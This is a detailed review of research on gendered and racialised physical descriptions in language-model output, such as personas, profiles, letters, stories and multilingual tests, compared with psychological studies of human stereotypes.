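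Like "hijab", the words "petite" and "curvy" don't seem to describe women in general. Both are on GPT-4's list for women, but the lists for specific groups suggest that they mostly describe different women. "Petite" is on the list for Asian women in all three models, and "curves" and "curvaceous" are on GPT-4's list for Latina women.

The next table lists GPT-4's words for women of each group, leaving out pronouns and most ethnic labels, beside words from a more recent study. In that study, Lutz and colleagues published the ten most frequent marked words for each group across all their prompts and the five openly available models they tested.

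| Women | GPT-4 (2023) | Five open models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, frame, golden | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, long, dark, golden, bun, heritage |
| Black | beautiful, strength, braids, curls, resilience, grace, crown, ebony | strength, resilience, resilient, justice, ancestors, sister, daughter |
| Latina | vibrant, cascades, beautiful, curves, curvaceous, rhythm | vibrant, proud, heritage, warm |
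| Middle Eastern | hijab, abaya, modest, long, adorned, flowing, beautiful | faith, heritage, tradition, warmth, modernity, independent |
| White | no list published | blonde, long, wavy, slender, curly, fair, approachable, yoga |

The words for Asian women barely changed between the two studies, even though different organisations built the models. "Petite", "almond-shaped", "delicate" and "golden" are in both columns. In one GPT-4 persona, an Asian woman's petite frame is "both elegant and unassuming" and lets her avoid "unnecessary attention", which links her size to her personality. Cheng and colleagues connect these words to Western films and other media that have portrayed Asian women as exotic and submissive.

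For Latina women they see a different tradition, which media scholars call tropicalism. It combines brown skin, bright colours, rhythmic music and sexual appeal. All three OpenAI models use "vibrant" for Latina women, as do the open ones. "Curves" and "curvaceous" are not in the later study's top ten, although they could be further down the list.

For Black women, the physical words in GPT-4's list are mostly about hair, including "braids", "curls", "coils" and "twists". "Crown" and "gravity" are probably about hair too, since the Black woman in GPT-4's published example calls her hair a crown and says it forms a "gravity-defying halo". Almost none of the open models' top words for Black women are physical.

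In this later study, attention to women's bodies depends heavily on race. Most of the ten words for Asian and White women describe looks, while those for Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern women mostly describe character, family, faith or heritage. The prompt probably contributed, because the researchers asked "How would you describe yourself?", which invites an answer about personality as much as appearance.

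The same study found that "strength" and "resilience" are among the open models' top ten words for Black men too. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found "resilient" and "resilience" mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. In the open models, these words therefore seem to reflect a stereotype of Black people more than one specific to Black women.

There is little evidence on how models describe men of different races. Cheng and colleagues published race-by-gender word lists for women and non-binary people but not for men, because they used men as a default group. The lists therefore don't show whether GPT-4 used "tall" and "athletic" more for Black men than for other men. The evidence that it did is a persona of a Black man who is 6'2" and a count of stereotype words that did not separate men from women.

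The open models' results are inconclusive. Their top words for Black men include none about height or build. Those for white men include "short", "feet", "blue" and "stubble", and those for Asian men include "slender". "Slender" distinguishes women in GPT-4's and ChatGPT's lists, which also suggests that the vocabulary for men's bodies varies by race.

Lutz and colleagues also used regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to test which factors affected the number of marked words. Women's descriptions had about as many as men's, with no significant difference in any of the five models. Hispanic personas' descriptions had roughly 3 to 14 more than White personas' in four of the models. These figures count all marked words, not just physical ones. They suggest that women's and men's descriptions differ more in which distinctive words they contain than in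 how many.

### Non-binary people

GPT-4's list for non-binary people has about 150 words, more than twice as many as its list for men or for women, and none refers to a part of the body. Most concern identity ("gender", "pronouns", "labels"), social rules ("norms", "expectations", "conform") or being true to oneself ("authentic", "embrace", "self-discovery"). The words about appearance are general, such as "androgynous", "clothing", "accessories" and "hairstyles". GPT-3.5's list is similar and includes "makeup" and "fashion", but not "jaw" or "lips".

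The list contains only words that are more common in these personas than in the comparison texts, so the personas may still mention body parts even though none are listed. For example, GPT-4 describes a Middle Eastern non-binary person as having "bold eyeliner" and "dark, luscious locks". Words about bodies also appear when the list covers a single race, such as "almond-shaped" for Asian non-binary people. The list does show that these descriptions are mainly about being non-binary. Personas of men and women discuss gender far less explicitly.

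ChatGPT is a partial exception. Its list for non-binary people includes "long", "waves", "delicate", "jewelry" and "makeup", which resemble its words for women. The list also includes "she", "her" and "girl", along with "felt", "journey" and "discovered". ChatGPT seems to have often written about someone who grew up being seen as a girl, though single words aren't enough to confirm this.

Some of the vocabulary may come from the label "non-binary", which Cheng and colleagues point out is already a negation. GPT-4's list includes "not", "neither", "nor" and "doesn't", and a model explaining the term has to mention what the person is not. However, the prompts don't ask for an explanation, and the models don't seem to explain what a man is.

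The open models show the same pattern, with "identity" and "gender" among the top words for nearly every non-binary group and "androgynous" the only clear physical descriptor in the five lists. Lutz and colleagues also measured how much the texts about each group differed in meaning by turning every text into an embedding and averaging the distances between pairs. In four of the five models, texts about non-binary people were significantly more alike than texts about men. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men in those models, but by a smaller amount.

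Stories give a similar result. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that GPT strongly associated "shoulders" and "appearance" with men, and "power", "kindness" and "compassion" with women. Only the men's words are plainly about the body or looks, so a model's emphasis on women's appearance may depend on the kind of text it is writing.

### Pleasant words

These descriptions are mostly positive in tone. Cheng and colleagues measured this with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to score text from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 (standard deviation 0.27), and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93 (standard deviation 0.15).

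Such high scores don't require extravagant praise. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with adjustments for features such as negation, and converts the total $x$ into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

A total of 8 gives a score of 0.90, and a total of 16 gives only 0.97. A paragraph with many mildly pleasant words therefore scores near the top of the scale. The averages also combine all 15 groups, so they don't show whether the models were more flattering about women than about men.

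The distinctive words in the paper's main lists are close to neutral, with an average VADER sentiment score of 0.05 and none below zero. VADER gives unrated words a zero, and its dictionary of emotional words probably has no rating for "jawline" or "petite".

A bias test that searches for insults or hostility would therefore pass these personas, since the lists contain words like "petite", "delicate" and "curvaceous" and no negative ones. The researchers saw the same pattern with their list of stereotypes about Black people. The insulting words "criminal", "lazy" and "violent" never occurred in the models' personas, while the complimentary words "tall" and "athletic" did.

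A better test would compare the words models use for women with those they use for men. Using "delicate" for women but not for men is evidence of a gender stereotype, whatever the word's tone.

The pleasant tone also depends on a neutral prompt. When Cheng and colleagues asked for descriptions of a person "that you dislike", the average score fell to −0.29. For a person "that you like", it was 0.055, oddly far below the scores for neutral prompts, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain why. Specifying a liked or disliked person also changed which words were distinctive, so the published lists describe the models' vocabulary for neutral prompts.

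### Other models and other prompts

Cheng and colleagues studied only OpenAI's models, in English and with American stereotypes in mind. Their categories would make less sense in many countries. "Asian", for example, covers people from Korea to India, but the words on GPT-4's list for them, such as "jet-black" and "epicanthic" (a fold of the upper eyelid), mostly fit East Asians. The prompts don't specify age, class, disability or body size, so we can't tell from the lists how a model would describe an old woman or a fat man.

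An older version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, used more words from lists of racial stereotypes than the version in the main study. That comparison covered race, so it doesn't show whether the newer version also used fewer gender stereotypes.

The lists also don't give rates for most of the words, so readers can't tell whether nearly all of the men GPT-4 describes have a beard or only a third of them.

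All these prompts named the person's gender. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) left it unspecified. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, such as "engineer" or "doctor", and sorted the texts by the pronouns and titles the models used. They collected at least 100 texts per gender for each occupation and prompt they analysed.

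Mickel and colleagues also changed Marked Words by adding general English text to the prior and tuning the settings, because the original tended to pick out very common words such as "the" and "be". For example, Cheng and colleagues' three lists for men all include "a", and their ChatGPT list for women includes "that".

They next checked whether the differences resembled those in texts where the prompt did name a gender. For each distinctive word in the texts about women, they measured the embedding distance to the closest distinctive word for women whose gender the prompt had specified. They averaged these distances, did the same with the words for specified men, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then repeated this for the texts about men. A negative result means that the words are closer to those for specified women than to those for specified men.

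In every occupation and model analysed, the results for women were negative and those for men were positive. The models therefore described women and men differently even when the request didn't mention gender, and the differences were much the same as when it did. This similarity was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, so the newer model was no improvement on this measure.

This is good evidence that naming the gender doesn't create the differences by itself. The groups of related words that distinguished women across all three models included those around "yoga", "empathy", "passion", "inspire" and "advocate". Men had a group with "sports" and "basketball". "Yoga" had already appeared on ChatGPT's list for women in 2023, and "sports" on all three lists for men. But a biography of an engineer has little reason to describe a jaw or a waist, so these texts can't show whether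 "jawline" and "petite" are equally persistent.

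## Do the same patterns appear in profiles, stories, letters and other languages?

Some of the same patterns appear in these settings. ChatGPT's reference letters use "beauty" and "stunning" more for women, and models associate beauty with women and strength with men in 30 languages. An invented character's height also helps indicate the character's gender, although the same would be true of real people. But few of these studies were designed to examine bodies, and several of the differences they found have little to do with looks.

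### Characters invented from a first name

Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, gave models a first name instead of a label such as "an Asian woman". Their GlobalBias dataset includes 400 names, ten for each combination of 20 ethnicities and two genders. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B each wrote three profiles for every name, or 1,200 per model.

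The prompt requests characters for an educational game and lists the fields to fill in, including height, build, and hair, eye and skin colour. Every character gets the same fields, so only the contents can differ, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' personas a model could mention a woman's lips and leave out a man's. The prompt also tells the model to avoid clichés and stereotypes and to treat all names the same.

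That instruction didn't always work. For Kazuyo, a Japanese woman's name, Claude 3 Opus invented a "petite" 5.2-foot librarian whose hobbies are bonsai gardening, origami and tea ceremonies. "Petite" was also a distinctive word for Asian women in Cheng and colleagues' personas.

To look for patterns across all the profiles, Siddique and colleagues trained a classifier on 70 per cent of them and had it predict gender in the remaining 360 profiles per model. They then removed one field at a time to see how much its accuracy changed.

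| Model | Accuracy on gender | Change without height | Change without build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% | −4.7 points | +1.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | −7.0 points | −0.8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.9% | −7.7 points | −1.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | −10.0 points | −1.1 points |

Guessing a character's gender would be right half the time. Siddique and colleagues conclude that height and build were both important for predicting gender, but their figures clearly support this only for height. Removing build lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points, or about seven profiles out of 360, and raised it for Llama 3. Build could still differ a lot between men and women, since removing it would have little effect if height provides mostly the same information. For example, if the classifier already uses the fact that a character is short, adding that she is petite improves its prediction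 little. Training a classifier on build alone would settle this.

Without height, the classifier was still right for 79 to 84 per cent of the profiles. Removing any other single field lowered the accuracy by no more than 2.5 points, so the remaining information about gender must be spread over several partly overlapping fields.

The published word tables cover hair and skin colour but don't show what the models wrote under height or build. Some of the colour entries are puzzling. GPT-4o's table links "blonde" with Turkish, Arab and Greek men as well as Nordic women, and Llama 3's links "dark" skin with French women. The researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which picks out words that are unusually rare in a group as well as words that are unusually common. "Blonde" may therefore be in the table for Arab men because GPT-4o almost never gave them blond hair.

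### How much would height reveal without any stereotyping?

Gender would be easy to guess from people's heights even if a model reproduced real heights perfectly. Suppose that men are 14 cm taller than women on average and that heights within each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm. A proper test would replace these round numbers with official statistics for the relevant countries.

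The best way to guess gender from height is then to say "man" for anyone above the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is 7 cm from each average, which is one standard deviation. About 84 per cent of men are above it and 84 per cent of women are below it, so the guess is right 84 per cent of the time. In general, if $g$ is the gap between the averages and $s$ is the standard deviation,

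$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above its average.

The classifier's 83.3 per cent for Llama 3 is therefore no higher than someone could achieve by guessing the gender of real people of these heights from height alone. GPT-4o's 93.9 per cent is higher, but the classifier was given the whole profile, including occupation and hobbies. Neither figure shows that the heights are stereotyped.

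The fair benchmark for these names is probably below 84 per cent. The names come from 20 ethnicities, and average heights differ between countries, so heights within each gender vary more than they would in one country. If this raised the standard deviation to 9 cm and the gap between men's and women's average heights stayed at 14 cm, height alone would identify gender 78 per cent of the time.

Better evidence would come from how much men's and women's heights overlap. In the assumed population, a randomly chosen woman is taller than a randomly chosen man about 8 per cent of the time. The table compares this figure with the figures for two imaginary models that get heights wrong in different ways.

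| Heights | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | Gender guessed correctly from height | Pairs in which the woman is taller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed population | 14 cm | 7 cm | 84% | 8% |
| Model with too little variety | 14 cm | 3.5 cm | 98% | 0.2% |
| Model with too large a gap | 20 cm | 7 cm | 92% | 2% |

The model with too little variety gives both sexes the right average height but has almost no tall women or short men. Each model in the GlobalBias study described 600 characters with women's names. In the assumed population, about 14 in 600 women are taller than the average man. If a model made none of its 600 women that tall, that would be good evidence that it treats men as tall and women as short.

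Siddique and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy but not the heights themselves, so their results don't settle the matter. Anyone who checks the heights will also need to find out how to read them, because the prompt asks for height in feet and a model might write "5.9" for either 5.9 feet (180 cm) or 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm).

Whether a model fails also depends on how one reads the instruction to "treat all names the same". Taken literally, it requires male and female characters to have the same range of heights, so any accuracy above 50 per cent is a failure, which is roughly how Siddique and colleagues read their results. But a model that made men taller by a realistic amount would still be following the other half of the instruction, because a realistic range of heights isn't a stereotype.

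The paper also concludes that larger models produce more stereotypical profiles. This is uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of three of the four models. The classifier's higher accuracy on GPT-4o's profiles could also partly reflect better recognition of names from around the world. If a model doesn't recognise Jingzhen as a woman's name, it can't write her a stereotypically feminine profile, and the classifier will do worse.

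Siddique and colleagues also combined the 400 names with 730 descriptors in short template sentences, instead of having a model write the text. They measured each sentence's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the sentence a higher probability. Llama 3 8B linked "tall" with Nordic men's names, "huge" and "massive" with English men's names, "very short" with Chinese and Japanese women's names, and "skinny" with Korean women's names. Its links between "small" and Chinese men's names and between "morbidly obese" and English women's names fit the usual gender stereotypes less well.

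Each of these links is weak evidence on its own. For each descriptor, the researchers checked which of 40 groups passed a 1 per cent significance cutoff. Random scores would produce at least one such group for about a third of the descriptors, or roughly 240, and the researchers found one for 147. Some of the links are plainly real, such as "Buddhist" with Thai names, but "bald-headed" with Baltic men could easily be chance.

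### Letters and sentences

A reference letter has little reason to mention anyone's looks, so words about appearance stand out more there than in a persona. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write letters from Wikipedia biographies. They swapped the names and genders to make a male and a female version of each biography, so any consistent difference between the letters must come from how the model responds to gender, not from the person's career. This produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

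The researchers ranked nouns and adjectives by odds ratio and published the top ten of each for women and men. ChatGPT's words for women include "beauty" and "stunning", and Alpaca's include "beauty", "beautiful" and "grace". No word for men clearly describes a body. ChatGPT's adjectives for men include "broad", which is also on the persona lists, but in a letter it more likely describes a man's experience than his shoulders.

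The association between women and beauty also appears in recommendation letters, where it could affect someone's career, but men's beards and muscles don't appear there. This would be expected if the model adapts to the setting, since a recommender might call a performer stunning but is unlikely to mention a candidate's jawline.

"Performer", "actor" and "actress" all rank near the top, so many of the biographies must be of entertainers, and "stunning" may describe a performance rather than someone's looks. Rare words can also rank high by chance, which probably explains why "orange", "weekly" and "none" made the lists. "Beauty" is less likely to be there by chance because it is on the women's list for both models. But the lists don't show how many letters contain it, and a word can rank high even if it occurs in only a few.

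Wan and colleagues mostly examined differences in how letters describe character. Their paper takes its title from two ChatGPT reference letters for students, which describe Kelly as well liked and good at working with others, and Joseph as a natural leader. In a smaller set of 120 letters, written from only a name, gender, age and occupation, they counted words on nine themes, which included leadership and ability but not appearance.

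For *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*, Soundararajan and Delany gave four models 299 adjectives in March 2024. Earlier research had classed these adjectives, such as "muscular" and "pretty", as masculine or feminine. They asked each model to write one sentence about a man and one about a woman for each adjective.

Llama 2 13B sometimes replaced the word it was given, even though the prompt said that each sentence must strictly use that word. Asked to describe a man with the word "pretty", it wrote, "The handsome man attracted many admiring glances." It also replaced "lovely" with "charming". Each substitute kept roughly the same compliment but is a word that English speakers more often use for men. Soundararajan and Delany saw this only occasionally, so it shows that the association between a word and a gender can override an instruction, not that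 it usually does.

The same model sometimes refused to describe women as "sexy", on the grounds that this would objectify them, but then used the word when the researchers repeated the request. Researchers who made the request only once could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which words the model will use to describe appearance.

The main measurement was whether the models added further masculine or feminine adjectives. An odds ratio above 1 means the extra adjectives were more likely to appear in sentences about men, and a ratio below 1 means they were more likely to appear in sentences about women.

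| Model | Extra masculine adjectives | Extra feminine adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

A model that follows stereotypes should be above 1 in the first column and below 1 in the second. Soundararajan and Delany conclude that all four models tend to match adjectives to gender, but the table shows this only for ChatGPT 4, where the effect is tiny. ChatGPT 3.5 added both kinds of adjective more often for women, and Llama 2 7B added both more often for men. With at most 299 sentences per gender, even the ratio of 1.37 falls just short of statistical significance. The figures cover all adjectives, so they wouldn't reveal a difference limited to words about bodies.

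Xu and colleagues collected product recommendations from GPT-4o, some of which were for grooming. The distinctive words for men include "electric" and "shaver", and those for non-binary people include "skincare", "fragrance" and "clothing". In the paper's table, no word passed the cutoff for women, but the discussion says that men had no distinctive words. Recommending electric shavers to men is consistent with the beards and stubble in the persona lists, though most men do have facial hair to shave.

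The lack of distinctive words for women is not good evidence that GPT-4o treated them neutrally. The researchers had only 75 responses per gender, and the problems with their version of the Marked Words formula affect these results too. Their prompt also asked why each product would suit the person's group, which comes close to requesting differences between groups. The gender differences Islam reported in climate messages are in tone, with more warmth for women and more assertiveness for men.

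### Stories

Lucy and Bamman found in 2021 that GPT-3's stories about men tended to involve politics, war, sports and crime. Later work suggests that such gender differences depend heavily on the kind of story the model has to write.

In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race Are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used photographs instead of words to convey gender. They showed 40 faces to four models that accept images: GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama 3.2. The faces belonged to ten Black women, ten Black men, ten White women and ten White men, all with neutral expressions and in similar lighting. For each face, every model wrote 50 roughly 50-word stories about the person's typical day.

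Software sorted the words in the stories into topics, including appearance. Ovis1.6 wrote about appearance more for women and Llama 3.2 more for men, each by about two percentage points. The other two models showed no significant difference. GPT-4 Turbo associated basketball slightly more with women, contrary to a common stereotype.

This is some evidence against the idea that models always emphasize women's looks. But the test was not sensitive, because a 50-word story about someone's day has little room for physical description, and there is no need to invent a face when the user has just supplied one. Lee and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lucy and Bamman's partly because war and politics rarely come up in a typical day.

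Lee and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the stories about different people were. In all four models, stories about women were more alike than stories about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. This agrees with what Lutz and colleagues found in most of their models, even though one study used pictures and the other used words.

A lack of variety can be a form of stereotyping even when no single story contains a stereotype. If a model describes many different kinds of day for men but much the same day for most women, it portrays women as more interchangeable. Counting words from a list could miss this completely, because two sets of stories could use "coffee" and "garden" equally often even if one set spread the words across many different plots and the other repeated the same few plots.

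All four models also wrote more uniform stories about people whose faces looked more typical of their gender. To measure typicality, the researchers asked 415 people to rate how male or female each face looked, on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether the effect was stronger for women than for men varied by model.

The finding about variety may not be reliable, for two reasons. With only ten faces per group, a few unusual ones could change the averages. The similarity score also reflects everything in a story, including the character's name. Lee and colleagues removed names before analysing topics, but they don't mention doing so before measuring similarity. If a model called most women Sarah and gave men a wider range of names, that alone would raise the similarity score for women.

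The results for race also complicate the explanation that models write less varied stories about groups with less power. In three of the four models, stories about White people were more alike than stories about Black people, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

### Thirty European languages

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. The researchers started with 3,565 English sentences from an earlier dataset, each matching one of 16 gender stereotypes. Three of the stereotypes are at least partly about bodies: women are beautiful, women are weak and men are strong. The researchers translated the sentences by machine and had professional translators check samples, which scored 90.8 out of 100 on average.

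The sentences are in the first person, such as "I am emotional". In English this doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, so the researchers add "he said" or "she said". In many other languages the grammar shows the speaker's gender, so they don't need to add anything. For example, a Slovak man writes "Som emotívny" and a Slovak woman writes "Som emotívna". Either way, the two sentences in each pair differ only in gender.

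The model doesn't write anything in this test. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each token of both sentences, and average them on a logarithmic scale to get a typical probability per token. If $p_m$ is this figure for the masculine sentence and $p_f$ the figure for the feminine one, the score is

$$r = \frac{p_m}{p_m + p_f}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the two versions are equally probable, and a higher score means that the masculine one is more probable. For example, typical probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08 give a score of 0.6. (The paper's printed formula has the masculine and feminine versions the wrong way round, but its description in words matches this one.)

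Because the score averages over the whole sentence, even a strong preference can look small. In a ten-token sentence where only the pronoun differs, if "she" is four times as probable as "he", the score is 0.465, which is close to the 0.5 that indicates equal probability. The same preference in a longer sentence would give a score even closer to 0.5. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking stereotypes than for judging how strong any one of them is.

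Models also tend to favour masculine forms, partly because these are more common in their training data. A score above 0.5 for a sentence about strength might only reflect this general tendency. Rowe and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline for each model and language by averaging the scores for seven masculine and seven feminine stereotypes. In their example, the baseline is 0.6 and the sentences about women being neat score 0.45, so they lean towards women by 0.15, even though the raw score is only slightly below 0.5.

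Rowe and colleagues found that "beautiful", "empathetic" and "neat" were among the strongest stereotypes about women, and that "strong", "leaders", "tough" and "professional" were the strongest about men. This ranking held across models and languages, with a few local exceptions. In Slovak, for instance, one of three European-built models linked strength with men only weakly.

Although the models associated strength with men, in most languages they either didn't associate weakness with women or associated it slightly more with men. The English personas were similar, describing men as muscular and women as resilient. In Slovenian, however, all three European-built models clearly associated weakness with women.

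The models also reversed the stereotype that men are sexual, more often using feminine grammar in sentences based on it. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the way writers sexualise women, which may also explain why GPT-4 used "curves" and "curvaceous" for Latina women.

Agreement between 30 languages is weaker evidence than it seems. The test uses translations of the same English sentences in every language, so it can show that one set of stereotypes is widespread but can't detect a Finnish or Maltese stereotype outside that set. A model trained on many languages may also carry over associations from one language to another, in which case the 30 results would not be independent.

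The test also differs from a persona request because the researchers start with a statement and see which gender the model links with it, while a user who asks for a persona starts with a gender and gets a description. A model might link "I am beautiful" with women and still write about a particular woman's job without mentioning her looks.

In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) had eight models write texts in German. They used prompts such as "Write a story about" followed by a common first name, a family role or an occupation, and compared how often words occurred in texts about women and men. Words about football were more common in texts about men, while words about art and fashion, such as those for "boutique" and "brush stroke", were more common in texts about women.

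The fashion words are the closest of these themes to appearance, but a story about a woman who owns a boutique doesn't have to describe what she is wearing. Some words may also appear because names such as Greta can lead a model to write about someone well known, as Gnadt and colleagues point out. The study therefore supports the finding that models give women and men different interests in German, as they do in English, but it provides little evidence about how they describe bodies.

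### Larger models and instruction tuning

Rowe and colleagues' clearest evidence about model size comes from five Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes, including "beautiful" and "strong", became stronger as the models got larger. The exceptions were the three that were weak to begin with: "weak", "sexual" and "providers".

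This comparison is better than the one between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama because the Qwen models come from one developer and their sizes are public. To compare other families, the researchers divided the average score for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones, so a ratio of 1 means no stereotyping. The ratio also rose with model size in every family they tested at more than one size.

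Larger models probably score as more stereotyped because they learn the patterns in their training text, including stereotypes, more completely. The differences between languages fit this explanation, since models generally scored as more stereotyped in languages their developers officially support than in languages the models learned only incidentally. A low score can therefore mean that a model barely understands a language. Few stereotypes would be a poor reason to choose a model for Maltese if it also writes Maltese badly.

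Some instruction-tuned models were more stereotyped than their base models, and others were less so. Developers often use instruction tuning to discourage offensive answers, but "beautiful" is a compliment, so a human rater would have no obvious reason to mark an answer down for it.

The largest model in the EuroGEST tests had only 14 billion parameters, and every model in these studies of profiles, letters, stories and languages came out before 2025. The trend with size may not continue in the much more capable models of 2026, whose developers have had more time to work on the problem. A probability test would also be hard to repeat on many of these newer models, because it needs the probability of every token in a sentence the researcher supplies, and companies that offer a model only through a website or paid service often don't provide those probabilities. For those models, researchers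 have to collect descriptions and count the words.

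## What has research on people found about physical gender stereotypes?

People hold many of the same physical stereotypes that appear in models' personas. In psychological studies, they rate the average man as more muscular and the average woman as more beautiful, and they describe some groups of men as tall and some groups of women as petite or curvy. But they also mention unflattering features, such as being overweight, that are missing from the models' word lists. One comparison found that Americans' beliefs about men's and women's bodies barely changed between the early 1980s and 2014.

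### From a body to a personality

In the 1980s, the psychologists Deaux and Lewis argued that gender stereotypes include roles (such as supporting a family), occupations (such as hairdresser), physical characteristics (such as strength or a soft voice) and sexual orientation, as well as personality traits (Moya and Moya-Garófano, 2021).

Deaux and Lewis published three experiments in 1984 on how the components of gender stereotypes affect one another. In two of them, college students learned a person's gender and either some of the person's traits or some of their role behaviours, then estimated how likely the person was to have other characteristics that people link with men or women. In the last experiment, students used information about each of four components, including physical characteristics, to judge the others.

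The students treated the components as connected, inferring a person's traits, roles and occupation from physical details. Specific information could also outweigh the person's gender. For example, students who learned that a man behaved in typically feminine ways might rely more on his behaviour than on his gender.

A likely reason is that people expect certain features to go together. Someone who has often read about burly labourers and delicate, gentle women may hear "delicate" and assume "gentle". This would happen even when they already know the person's gender, so the physical detail does more than help them guess it.

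If readers treat personas the same way, a physical descriptor can suggest a personality that the text never mentions. A reader might assume that a petite woman is quiet or that a broad-shouldered man is a good leader. Word counts would miss these assumptions because they happen in the reader's mind.

### The physical words that people rate

Psychologists later measured stereotypes with fixed sets of words. Cejka and Eagly (1999) and Diekman and Eagly (2000) developed scales for personality, cognitive and physical stereotypes using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups words people tend to rate alike. Bosak, Eagly and colleagues (2017), in *Women and Men of the Past, Present, and Future*, used a version with five words per scale. The masculine physical words were "physically strong", "forceful", "muscular", "robust" and "heavyset". The feminine ones were "sexy", "cute", "beautiful",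 "pretty" and "gorgeous".

These words cover two of the main themes in the models' personas, men's build and women's beauty. They don't cover height, beards, jaws, or women's softness or small size. One of the models' lists for women includes "gentle", which is on the feminine personality scale.

The masculine words mostly describe size and strength, while all five feminine words are judgments of attractiveness. The models' lists also contain more judgments for women than for men. But the scales can't show that people think this way without prompting, because researchers chose the words and participants couldn't rate men as "handsome" or women as "slim".

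Bosak and colleagues gave the scales to 150 university students, about two-thirds of them women, in Ghana in 2008. Each student rated either the average man or the average woman, in 1950, the present or 2050. Ratings ran from 1 (very unlikely to have the characteristic) to 7 (very likely). The table shows the results for the present, for which 25 students rated each sex.

| Words rated | Average woman | Average man | Difference |
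|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine physical | 3.69 | 5.59 | 1.90 |
| Feminine physical | 6.34 | 3.80 | 2.54 |
| Masculine personality | 4.07 | 5.73 | 1.66 |
| Feminine personality | 6.10 | 4.59 | 1.51 |
| Masculine cognitive | 4.50 | 5.20 | 0.70 |
| Feminine cognitive | 5.40 | 4.55 | 0.85 |

The students saw larger differences between women's and men's bodies than between their personalities or minds. The largest difference was for words about beauty.

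Part of that difference may come from the words themselves. English speakers seldom call a man "pretty" or "gorgeous", even if they find him very attractive. The students' average rating for men was 3.80, close to the middle of the scale, so they didn't think of men as ugly. A neutral word such as "good-looking" might have produced a smaller difference.

The difference in strength is partly accurate, since men are stronger than women on average. Ratings on a seven-point scale don't show whether the students exaggerated the difference. To find out, researchers would have to ask them to estimate something measurable, such as the percentage of women who can lift a given weight.

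Rating scales also make people consider every word, including ones they would never have thought of themselves. In Nicolas and Caliskan's terms, the scales measure a stereotype's direction but not its representativeness. A student might agree that the average man is muscular but not mention muscles when describing a man.

### Have beliefs about bodies changed?

*The Times They Are a-Changing … or Are They Not?* (Haines, Deaux and Lofaro, 2016) provides the most direct evidence of change over time. Participants rated how likely a typical man or woman was to have various characteristics, including physical ones, and the study compared ratings from the early 1980s with new ones from 2014.

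The American magazine Reason quotes the paper's summary, which reports "virtually no difference" between the two periods in how strongly people distinguished men's and women's physical characteristics. The same was true of personality traits, occupations and male roles, but stereotyping of the female role increased.

This result is about the gap between the ratings of men and women, which can stay the same even when both ratings change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in 1983 gave a typical man a 70 per cent chance of being strong and a typical woman a 40 per cent chance. If people in 2014 said 80 and 50 per cent, they would think a typical woman was more likely to be strong than people did in 1983, but the gap would still be 30 points.

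The two groups of participants also differed in more than the year they were studied. If the 2014 group held more traditional views than most Americans at the time, the comparison would hide a real decline in stereotyping.

Opinion polls avoid some of this problem because they can represent the whole population. *Gender stereotypes have changed but the changes are surprising* (Eagly, 2019) describes an analysis of 16 nationally representative American polls from 1946 to 2018. The results concern competence, communion (being warm and caring) and agency (being assertive and ambitious), so they don't show whether beliefs about bodies changed.

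Different parts of a stereotype can change in different ways. According to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, most Americans now see women and men as equally competent. In 2018, 86 per cent said the sexes were equally intelligent, 9 per cent said women were more intelligent and 5 per cent said men were. But the belief that women are more communal has grown stronger, and the belief that men are more agentic hasn't weakened. Neither trend is therefore a good guide to beliefs about physical characteristics.

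Bosak and colleagues asked some of the Ghanaian students to rate people in 1950 or 2050. On the masculine physical words, ratings of men and women differed by 2.30 points for 1950, 1.90 for the present and 0.47 for 2050. On the feminine physical words, the differences were 1.64, 2.54 and 0.82.

The students therefore expected men's and women's bodies to become much more alike. The rating for the average man rose from 3.80 to 5.34, while the rating for the average woman was still 6.16 in 2050, so they didn't expect women to become much less beautiful. Bosak and colleagues suggest that Western media may be changing ideas about bodies in Ghana. They also point out that these are present-day beliefs about the past and future, not what people believed in 1950.

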